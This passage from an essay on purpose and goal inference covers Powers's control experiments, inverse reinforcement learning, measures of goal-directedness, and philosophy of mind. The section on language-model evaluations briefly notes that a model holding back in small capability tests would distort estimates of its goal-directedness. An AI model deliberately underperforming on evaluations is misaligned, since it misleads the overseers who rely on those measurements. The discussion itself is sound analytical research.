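If the disturbance pushes the cursor up by 12 millimetres, only a handle movement that would lower it by 12 millimetres will keep it in place. In a typical one-minute run, the cursor strayed from its position by about 2 per cent of the full scale, and the track of the handle was almost a mirror image of the disturbance.

Powers estimated how strongly people opposed the disturbance by fitting a computer simulation to their movements. The measure is the loop gain, which says how much correction comes back round the loop for each unit of error that remains. With the minus sign of negative feedback left out, it was at least 30. The remaining error is then:

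error = disturbance / (1 + loop gain) = disturbance / 31

So a disturbance that would have moved the cursor 31 millimetres moves it only 1, because the handle takes back the other 30.

The size of the disturbance and the position of the handle usually had a correlation above 0.99, while the cursor's correlation with either was usually below 0.1. The cursor was the person's only source of information about the disturbance, but a psychologist looking for the cause of the hand movements would probably have dismissed it because of these low correlations. They were low because good control removes most of the variation that would have shown what the person was responding to.

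Another run shows most clearly what a disturbance adds to observation. Powers asked people to move the cursor in a slow, regular rhythm. While the computer added no disturbance, the handle and the cursor moved in the same rhythm, and an observer could not have told which of them the person was trying to keep regular. When the disturbance began, the cursor kept its rhythm but the handle moved erratically, which showed that the person had moved the handle regularly only to keep the cursor regular.

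Powers also warned that a relation between stimulus and response may describe the surroundings rather than the animal. If a bird turns its head to follow a bug, the angle of its head matches the angle of the bug almost exactly. Any system that keeps the image in the middle of the eye has to turn by that amount, whatever is going on in its brain, so the match doesn't show that the bird has a finely calibrated reflex. To demonstrate this, Powers changed how much the cursor moved for a given movement of the handle, making it respond less near the middle of the range and more toward the ends. People's hand movements changed to compensate, and most people didn't notice the difference.

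### Finding the right cursor

A harder version had four cursors, each with its own disturbance. One handle moved all four, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Powers asked each person to choose one cursor and hold it steady. The hand always affected all four cursors, so an observer could not tell from its movements alone which one the person had chosen.

The test finds it by comparing variances, a standard measure of how widely something varies. Suppose the handle and a cursor's disturbance each have a variance of 1. If they are unrelated, the variances add up and the cursor's variance should be 2. If the person is controlling that cursor, the handle opposes the disturbance, and with a correlation of −0.99 we get:

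variance of the cursor = 1 + 1 − (2 × 0.99) = 0.02

This is a hundredth of what we expected. Powers reported typical runs by practised subjects rather than group averages, but a difference of this size is hard to attribute to chance. When he then covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it, but covering the other cursors made no difference.

The test also shows that the heating does not control the reading on the wall thermometer, even though that reading returns to 20 as reliably as the room temperature does. If we warm the thermometer's bulb between finger and thumb, the boiler does nothing to bring the reading down. If we warm the thermostat's own sensor, the boiler goes off and the room gets cold, so strictly speaking the heating controls the temperature at its sensor. The ball in a bowl passes the first three steps, since the bowl opposes any push,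 but it fails the last because it has no sensor we could block to stop it rolling back.

Powers applied the same reasoning to animals pressing levers. If an animal gets one pellet for every *n* presses and is controlling how much food it receives, then:

presses per hour = *n* × (preferred pellets per hour − free pellets per hour)

A rat that prefers 60 pellets an hour should press 600 times an hour when each pellet requires ten presses, and 1,200 times when it requires twenty. If the experimenter adds 20 free pellets an hour, the rat on the ten-press schedule should slow to 400 presses, and with 60 free pellets it should stop. Powers said that these predictions agreed with what experimenters had observed, and he recommended free food as a way to measure the preferred rate. The drop in pressing is weak evidence on its own, because nearly every theory predicts that a well-fed rat will work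 less. The increase in pressing when each pellet requires more presses is stronger evidence. That increase has a limit, however, and Powers noted that the effort required by very demanding schedules is itself a disturbance.

### Goals that are not on the list

Each of these experiments tests a goal that somebody has already thought of. Powers showed the difficulty by asking people to hold constant some aspect of the four cursors other than a single cursor's position. Most were baffled at first, but eventually they found that they could keep two cursors level with each other, keep three in a straight line, or hold three at a fixed angle. Including the positions of single cursors, a person could control at least sixteen things, though only one at a time.

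Suppose someone is keeping the first and fourth cursors level, and a tester considers only the four cursors individually. Both cursors wander together, following the average of their two disturbances. If the disturbances are independent and equally strong, each cursor's variance is a third of what the tester expects, compared with a hundredth for a cursor that someone is holding still. He might well attribute this to chance and conclude that the person was not controlling anything. He will find that the *gap* between the cursors hardly changes only if he thinks to test it.

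A longer list of candidate goals does not help if two of them always change together. A cursor's height above the bottom of the screen and its distance below the top are an obvious example. The food and the light in Tolman's maze are more troublesome, because an experimenter may not notice that they are separate candidates. Researchers have since proved results about which goals interventions can identify, but someone still has to decide which candidates to consider.

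Passing the test also does not show whose goal it is. In one of Powers's runs he told people where to hold the cursor, and in another he let them choose. Apart from the cursor's position, the results were the same. He concluded that the person sets the reference value, even when complying with an instruction. But someone with only the recordings could not tell which position Powers had chosen.

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, tries to distinguish machines from living things by how their reference values are changed. A driver can raise a cruise control's target speed by pressing a button. The driver has no such button, and may see a lower speed limit and accelerate just to annoy his passenger. An experimenter can also test for this difference by trying to change the goal from outside. But if the cruise control's buttons jammed at 65 miles per hour,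 it would resist instructions as much as the driver does, and nobody would think it had therefore chosen its speed.

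## What can be proved about inferring goals from behaviour

Powers could find out what a person was controlling only if he had already thought of it as a possibility. Computer scientists have studied a much easier version of the problem, in which the observer has a complete list of possible goals and knows what the agent would do in every situation it could meet, including ones that never arise. Even then, she cannot determine the goal from the behaviour unless she also assumes something about how well the agent pursues its goals.

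### From behaviour back to reward

In reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's policy, meaning what the agent does in each situation, and looks for a reward function that this policy would maximise.

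Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour in 2000 and pointed out the problem that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. If every action earns 0, every course of action has the same total, so whatever the agent does is optimal. A mouse that runs straight to a piece of cheese is maximising a reward for cheese, but it is also maximising a reward of zero, as it would be if it stayed asleep.

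We can exclude this solution by looking for a reward function under which the observed policy does *better* than the alternatives. Some ambiguity remains, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to each doesn't change which policy is best, but this is as harmless as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A more important ambiguity is that the mouse may like either the cheese or the corner where the cheese is. An experimenter can settle that by moving the cheese. If she sees the agent behave optimally in enough different environments, she can work out all its rewards apart from their scale.

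But this only works if the agent's behaviour really is optimal for its rewards, and people's behaviour often isn't.

### A robot that always presses left

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They described an agent by two things, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns the reward function into a policy *π*, and contains all the agent's skill, bias and stupidity:

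*p*(*R*) = *π*

The observer knows the policy *π* and wants to find the planner *p* and the reward function *R* that produced it. This is a little like knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and having to find them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce *π*. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

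A planner that ignores rewards may look like a cheat, but less peculiar planners cause the same trouble. Imagine a robot with two buttons that always presses the left one. At least three descriptions fit:

| Description | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser that values left | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Minimiser that values right | 0 | 1 | Picks the lower reward |
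| Device with no goal | 0 | 0 | Presses left whatever the rewards |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct descriptions of these three kinds for any policy, however complicated.

Nobody would seriously suggest that the robot wants to press right and fails every time, but people do consistently fail at things they want. The behaviour of the patient with purpose tremor does not by itself show whether he is trying to drink and failing, or spilling the drink on purpose.

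Armstrong and Mindermann's own example is a poker player called Alice, who holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She would lose only if Bob held four tens. She may want to win Bob's money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that he has the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but each leads her to call when combined with the matching belief. In practice we could watch her play when she knew Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting her behaviour there would already assume a great deal about how people think.

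Earlier attempts to define goals by behaviour often ran into the difficulty that an observer must know what a thing *would* have done. Here the observer knows all of this and still can't determine the goal. A determined behaviourist could reply that if two descriptions agree about everything the agent would do in every circumstance, there is no further fact about which is correct. This is consistent, but the behaviourist can then no longer say that the patient with the tremor is failing to drink, as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow certainly wanted to say, because the description on which the patient is succeeding at spilling is just as good.

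### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One way to measure simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not rescue the inference:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be used to generate it. A program for the pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
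2. Each of the three odd descriptions needs only the policy and a few extra lines of program. The device, for example, is the policy plus a reward of zero.
3. So the odd descriptions are about as simple as any description that fits.

A further result is that putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of their description. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

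Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the description most of us would call reasonable is considerably longer than the odd ones. A good description of a person has to include the size of her mistakes. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that gets such details right will be long. The conjecture is plausible for people and less so for button-pressing robots, but the argument about the minus signs does not depend on it.

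The length of a description depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct description is a single character and all the others run to thousands of pages, but they would need to know the correct description already.

People still work out what other people want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that we did not get these assumptions from observation alone. On this view, we can infer goals from behaviour, but only by adding a premise that the behaviour does not supply.

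### Rewiring the buttons

Suppose the robot presses the left button, which lights a lamp, rather than the right button, which rings a bell. If we swap the wires and the robot moves to the right button, its choice depends on what the buttons do and not just on where they are. If it stays with the left button, either the lamp did not determine its choice or the robot could not tell that we had swapped the wires.

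Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this kind of intervention to define an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. An ordinary thermostat seems not to qualify. If someone replaced the boiler with a cooling unit, the thermostat would still switch the unit on in a cold room. Perry had made much the same complaint. The thermostat together with its engineer might qualify, since the engineer would change the wiring.

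The definition gives a yes or no answer, whereas *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates a probability. The paper draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we treat something as an agent when this is a good way to predict it. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because "switch on below 20" and "keep the room near 20" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

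They start by treating the two kinds of explanation as equally likely, and then use Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability of the behaviour if the thing is an agent, and *D* is the probability of the behaviour if it is a device. A device has a fixed probability of each action in each kind of situation. An agent has a goal and chooses the best action for it, but makes mistakes at a certain rate. Nobody knows the device's probabilities or the agent's mistake rate beforehand, so every value from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely.

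We can apply this to the robot. It presses left ten times, with the lamp always on the left. If *q* is a device's unknown probability of pressing left, the average probability of ten left presses is

*D* = ∫₀¹ *q*¹⁰ d*q* = 1/11

An agent that wants the lamp also gets 1/11. So does an agent that wants the bell, because its rate of mistakes might be close to 1. The evidence therefore favours none of the three descriptions in the table, so the probability that the robot is an agent stays at one half.

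Now we put the robot in ten rooms of different colours, each with its own wiring, and it presses the lamp button in every one. A device that senses only the colour needs a separate rule for each room, and each rule had an even chance of giving the right press, so *D* is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. An agent that wants the lamp still gets 1/11, which gives

P(agent | behaviour) = (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/1024) ≈ 0.99

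But the agent that wants the bell and always chooses wrongly also gets 1/11. Changing the environment has made us nearly certain that the robot is an agent, but we still can't tell which of the two goals it has. If we assume that agents choose correctly more than half the time, the lamp becomes 2,047 times as likely as the bell. Armstrong and Mindermann have this sort of premise in mind, and no number of extra rooms would have supplied it.

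The figure of 99 per cent also depends on what a device can sense. If it can detect which button the lamp is wired to, two rules cover all ten rooms. With the lamp on the left in five of them, the probability that the system is an agent falls to 77 per cent. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, and call their definition relative because the answer varies with the observer's knowledge.

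### A score for a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how strongly behaviour points to a particular goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares two predictions of what the agent will do. One assumes that it is pursuing the goal, and the other that it is acting at random:

MEG(*π*) = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( ln *m*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

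In this formula, *d* is the action the agent takes in situation *s*, *n* is the number of actions available, and the sum covers all the agent's decisions. E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour. Each *m* is a model of an agent that pursues the goal with a certain degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible, hence the term "maximum entropy". The measure uses the *m* that best predicts the agent's actual behaviour.

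Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, each equally often. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model then gives a probability of 0.8 to going toward the cheese and 0.2 to going away, while the random prediction is 0.5 for each:

MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, while one that chooses at random scores 0.

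A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention this and suggest giving a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance. This would make the measure tidier, but it is a decision to interpret consistent failure as avoidance. Even if it scores negatively, the mouse might want the cheese and consistently go the wrong way.

The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. The robot that always presses left gets the maximum score for the goal of pressing left, and anything else that behaves predictably gets the maximum if we take its own actions as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend looking at effects outside the agent. In a simulated grid with a cliff along one side, they found that the scores of optimal agents fell as the target grew from one square to four. This makes sense, because succeeding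 at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

### Language models that stack blocks

These formulas have a practical use in testing large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model that does a job badly may lack the ability or may not be applying it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell the two apart by estimating the ability separately:

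goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and a typical measurement is wrong by about a tenth of the block's height, but the model can measure as often as it likes. A separate test asks it only to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use its errors on that test to simulate how tall its towers would be if it took the same care throughout. In an invented example, if random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 18 and the model's own average 17, it scores 2/3. A clumsy model can still get full marks, because if the simulated towers also averaged 17, it would score 1.

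Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. All the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them, and its towers were not the best possible. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

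Thomas Kwa, in a forum comment headed *GDM paper*, gives scores of over 95 per cent for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and over 70 per cent for GPT-4. He considers the test mostly saturated, meaning that scores are already too high for it to show whether later models are more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues instead emphasise the shortfall, which was clearest in information-gathering tasks. Both descriptions can be right. Companies have released much stronger models since.

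The models came out in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them, though it is less clear what. The method assumes that a model does its best in the small tests. If it holds back there too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. They also acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be making a partial effort at accuracy, or a full effort at a mixture of accuracy and speed. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, since the same behaviour fits both explanations.

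### Cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. They first change the mouse example in three ways, each of which makes random behaviour look the same as pursuing the goal as well as possible. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. If a stone replaces the mouse, it cannot move, so lying still is the best it can do. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it runs.

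MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this by proving that an agent always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, so the stone scores zero for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such a case, so the measure rates every behaviour as equally goal-directed. This hardly matters for the stone, but it matters more for a mouse that carefully searches every corner of a maze with no cheese. The mouse scores zero for cheese although it may be looking for some, which is the same problem as with the cat at the empty mousehole. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. An experimenter could put cheese in the maze to test this.

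Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it or relief from hunger. It may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. An experiment can distinguish between any two of these goals, but somebody can always describe a third that fits either result.

Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. When one mouse sees the other heading away from the cheese, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The mouse faces the same difficulty as the human observer, and its best move depends on the answer. This makes the mathematics much harder, because each mouse's behaviour depends on what it thinks the other is trying to do.

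Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, and does not reveal an underlying property of the system. They are right that there is no score until someone has chosen which goals and actions to consider, and MacDermott and colleagues agree that this choice makes a great difference. But once the observer has chosen, the mouse's behaviour determines whether it scores 0.19 or 0.69. Samengo's boundaries work in the same way. Both therefore depend on the observer less than beauty in the eye of the beholder does. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations than assign them goals. That may well be a better way to find out whether an agent is safe, but anyone who wants to know what the agent is after will still have to interpret its behaviour.

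### Reading beliefs and goals from inside

An observer can know an agent's goal, and know that it is competent, but still be unable to predict what the agent will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that tries to get good results for as many patients as possible. It knows that treatment A gives a good result in 40 per cent of its usual patients and treatment B in 60 per cent, so it prefers B.

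Then some new patients arrive who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier results equally well. One implies that B will work for 80 per cent of the new patients and A for 20 per cent, while the other implies that A will work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. An observer who does not know which model the AI has learned cannot predict what it will prescribe. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when past behaviour rules out a choice in such a new environment. Roughly, a choice is easier to rule out if the new condition was already common among the old patients.

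Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside an agent will help to identify its goals, partly because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that networks do not encode goals, because raw weights are hard to interpret, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the program may have been at fault.

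Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined the activity of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it tried to find its way through grids to a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went toward the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its moves do not show whether it sought the key for its own sake or because it expected to need it.

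They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal activity. The reconstruction labelled about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and, on average, placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of its mistakes came from representing the grid inaccurately rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

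The evidence is weaker than that figure makes it look. Often more than one of the four moves is good, so some of the agreement is probably chance, and overall the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the reconstruction did. Arghal and colleagues also altered the internal activity to see whether the moves would change. Altering a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once at certain other points. The model may therefore contain the information they found without using it in that form.

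Even a perfect reconstruction would show only the position the model assigns to the goal square. A model trying to avoid that square would need to represent its position just as accurately.

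## Same behaviour, different inner workings

A man who flings out his arm may be throwing something or, in an example from the philosopher Ned Block, dancing to get ants off. The motions are the same, but his mental state determines which he is doing. A behaviourist can still tell the two apart, because the dancer would stop if somebody brushed off the ants and the thrower would not. Two systems that would do the same thing in every circumstance, including ones that never arise, would be harder for a behaviourist to explain. If one could have a purpose that the other lacks, purpose is not a pattern in behaviour, even if behaviour is good evidence of it.

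### Goals as a way of predicting

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defends an account of goals on which no such pair could exist. He starts from three ways of predicting what something will do. The first uses physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The second assumes that the thing works as designed, which lets anyone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has brass wheels or silicon chips inside. The third, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

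According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs and desires to it really has them, and there is nothing more to having them. A thermostat qualifies because we can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. He admits that it is about the least interesting case worth considering, but he finds no point between thermostats and people at which real beliefs begin.

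By using the word "ought", Dennett openly makes the kind of assumption about an agent's competence that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. He starts by supposing that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers his estimate only when he has to. He therefore does not infer goals from behaviour alone, though anyone can apply his method and check the predictions.

Dennett also raises an obvious objection to his own view. The lectern in his lecture room stayed where it was, as a rational lectern would if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. He excludes the lectern because attributing this belief and desire to it doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew that it would stay put, and invented the belief and desire to match.

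This answer leads to a more serious objection, that goals may be a convenient fiction for people who do not know how a thing works. An engineer who understands thermostats can predict them without mentioning beliefs. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with a version in which Martians can predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street, and we are as simple to them as thermostats are to us. The Martians would never need to suppose that we want anything. It seems to follow that we have goals from our own point of view but not from theirs.

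Dennett replies that the Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors, but would miss that any number of other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. They would see this only if they saw all those movements as ways of ordering shares. In another example, a caller tells Mrs Gardner that he is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to bring a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian could predict this only by calculating everything that happens on the road, including the braking at a junction that prevents a collision.

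So we choose whether to take the intentional stance, but not whether it works. This helps answer one of Bedau's objections to the idea that goals depend on the observer. He argues that there must be forms of life that nobody will ever discover, and that they presumably have goals although no one takes an interest in them. On Dennett's view, they do have goals if the stance *would* predict their behaviour.

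### Patterns that are really there

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes the claim more exact. He printed pictures of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form stripes, and added random errors. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. But if only nine dots are wrong, we can describe the stripes once and list the exceptions. Identifying each wrong dot takes ten bits, so the list takes about 90 bits. By his definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. If every dot has an even chance of being wrong, describing the stripes saves no bits, so there is no pattern left.

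Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are patterns in people's behaviour. He compares them with a pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange a few trillion cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who knew only the rule could predict every cell, one step at a time, while one who recognised the chess player could work out a good move for white in her head and predict that the computer would play it. She would sometimes be wrong, since the program might play badly, but she would need far less calculation.

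The drawback is that one stretch of behaviour may contain more than one pattern. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who disagree about what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Each can predict most of what she does and dismisses his failures as noise. They may disagree even about whether she will kill herself, and one correct prediction does not prove Brown right if Jones does equally well in the long run. Dennett holds that in that case no deeper fact makes either account the true one. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate, and that Dennett avoids saying how patterns in behaviour relate to the physical level. The objection has some force because, although a pattern that helps us to predict Ella is certainly real, most of us think that she either has a particular intention or does not.

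### A machine that looks everything up

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacks a behaviourist view of intelligence with an imaginary machine that holds typed conversations. In steps, the argument is:

1. On the behaviourist view, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.
2. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
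3. So a large team with unlimited time could list all those in which one side's replies are sensible.
4. A machine could store the list, find a conversation that begins as the present one has begun, and type the next sentence. It would then have the capacity.
5. Such a machine is not intelligent.
6. So intelligence is not just this capacity, and depends partly on what goes on inside.

Block concedes a lot to the behaviourist. He assumes that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence, and he considers what the machine would have said as well as what it does say. The programmers might give it the replies his Aunt Bertha would make. Even so, he writes, it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because other people thought of everything it says. He also does not require a machine to work as we do. Martians with quite different minds could be intelligent, as long as they did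 not work like this machine.

Block compares his machine with Jones, a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, then copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and so on. The example applies to purpose as well as intelligence. Jones's moves threaten the enemy king and defend his own, but he need not have either purpose, or even know the rules well. An observer could expose Jones by sending one of the grandmasters home, but could not expose Block's machine that way, because its replies are already stored in it.

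Nobody could build the complete machine. If 10¹⁵ different sentences make sense and an hour's conversation has 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that a claim about what intelligence *is* fails if there is even one possible exception. He is right, but an observer will never meet a machine with a complete table, so an hour of sensible conversation is still good evidence that a machine is doing something better than looking up replies.

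Responding to an early version of Block's paper, Dennett suggested another way to avoid its conclusion. He proposed counting sensible replies as intelligence only if the machine avoids this explosive growth in what it has to search. Block points out that this concedes his conclusion, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine.

Block briefly describes a robot that we can use to adapt the argument to purpose. He argues that an intelligent being would do perfectly well with senses that registered the world in small enough steps, and that such senses could receive only a finite number of different sequences in an hour. A table could therefore list a movement for each sequence. Suppose a robot with such a table hunts for a pin. It looks in the sewing box, picks up a bit of bright wire, puts it back and keeps looking. It would stop for a pin but not for a button. A behaviourist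 has to say that the robot has the purpose of finding a pin, while a critic will say that it only looks up entries and that any purpose belongs to the programmers.

The critic's step is weaker for purpose than it was for intelligence. A thermostat that looked up its responses in a two-line table, "below 20, on" and "otherwise, off", would control the room as well as any other. Nobody would call either device intelligent, but people who think the ordinary thermostat has a purpose have no reason to deny that the one with the table has one too. So if the robot lacks a purpose, its use of a table cannot by itself be the reason.

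Perhaps the robot lacks any one thing that makes its search a search for a pin. In a car with cruise control, changing one stored number changes how the car responds to every hill. To make the robot look for a button, an engineer would have to rewrite a vast number of separate entries. She could instead ask it to look for a button, but this would work only because the programmers had included her request and everything that might follow it. The entries for opening the sewing box and for putting back the wire belong together only because the programmers had a pin in mind when they wrote both. Block adds that his machine would be equally unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident. If the robot had come about that way, it would still go through the sewing box, though nobody would ever have had a pin in mind.

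### Inner states that resemble desires

Andrew Woodfield's *Teleology* (1976) requires an inner state of the right kind. Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983), who reviewed the book, explain that Woodfield analysed purpose by desire and belief, as Richard Taylor had in 1950, but said more about how these must lead to the act. In their example, Peter takes an antibiotic to cure his flu. He wants to be cured and believes that the antibiotic will help. These two states start and sustain a desire to take it, and once he believes that the time is right, this desire produces an inner state that controls the act itself. (Antibiotics do not cure flu, which does no harm to the example, because Peter's purpose depends on what he believes.)

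According to Okasha, Woodfield regarded this as our core concept of a goal, and added a broader one that covers anything resulting from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. He did not think that behaviour and its benefits were enough. He imagined a calf that, because of a genetic fault, sucks the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. Sucking the tail does the calf no good, but the calf is still trying to do it.

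Woodfield thought that negative feedback explains how a system is controlled to achieve a purpose, not what it is to have one. A fish thrashing in a net is trying to escape, although its senses do not guide every movement. He also suspected that thermostats may have no purpose, and that we think they do partly because we project the maker's purpose onto them.

It therefore matters how closely a state must resemble a desire. Ernest Nagel complained that nothing in a tadpole's genetic material usefully resembles a desire to become a frog, and Okasha thinks he had a strong case. Machines raise the same problem. Block described a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime. If a customer puts in a nickel, the machine enters a state in which it will sell the Coke for one more nickel, and Block called this state a low-level analogue of a desire for a nickel. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* rejects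 the comparison and offers the thermostat as a better model. That seems right, because closing the switch is a way of warming the room, whereas nothing the vending machine does is a way of getting a nickel. But this reason for calling the thermostat's state desire-like depends on what the state makes the thermostat do. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues, who accept Woodfield's analysis of purpose, also worry that desire and belief may be as puzzling as purpose.

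Fred Dretske tried to explain what gives an inner state its meaning without assuming beliefs or desires. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that the state must cause a movement *because* of what it indicates. It is not enough for the state to indicate something and also cause a movement. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. Some state in its brain already occurs whenever the light is on, but at first this does not affect pressing. Training links the state to the movement because the state indicates the light. From then on, the state has the function of indicating the light, and it can do so wrongly, for example when a reflection sets it off.

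Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect. In the rat, a brain event triggers the press, and the fact that such events indicate the light helps explain why they lead to pressing.

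Engineers connected a thermostat's metal strip to the switch because the strip bends as the temperature changes. What the strip indicates helps explain the connection, but only because the engineers knew about it. The same is true of the robot's table, because the programmers chose its entries.

Dretske's account also implies that inspecting the rat's brain would not be enough. Suppose an exact copy of the trained rat came together by accident a moment ago. It would press the bar in the same circumstances and have the same connections in its brain, but none of them would be there because of what anything indicated. The two rats would differ only in their pasts. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine reliable correlation with function fails, though parts of the failure point toward a better theory. Dretske's account also faces the problem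 Tolman had with the food and the light in his maze. If the bulb clicks whenever it comes on, the rat's inner state correlates with the click as reliably as with the light, and the training does not show which of the two that state indicates.

### Are human purposes borrowed too?

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) denies that the right behaviour is enough for understanding, even when it comes from the right program. He imagines himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters. His answers might be as good as a native speaker's, although he understands no Chinese. He suggests that we find it natural to say an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes, and he does not take such descriptions as evidence that the door knows anything.

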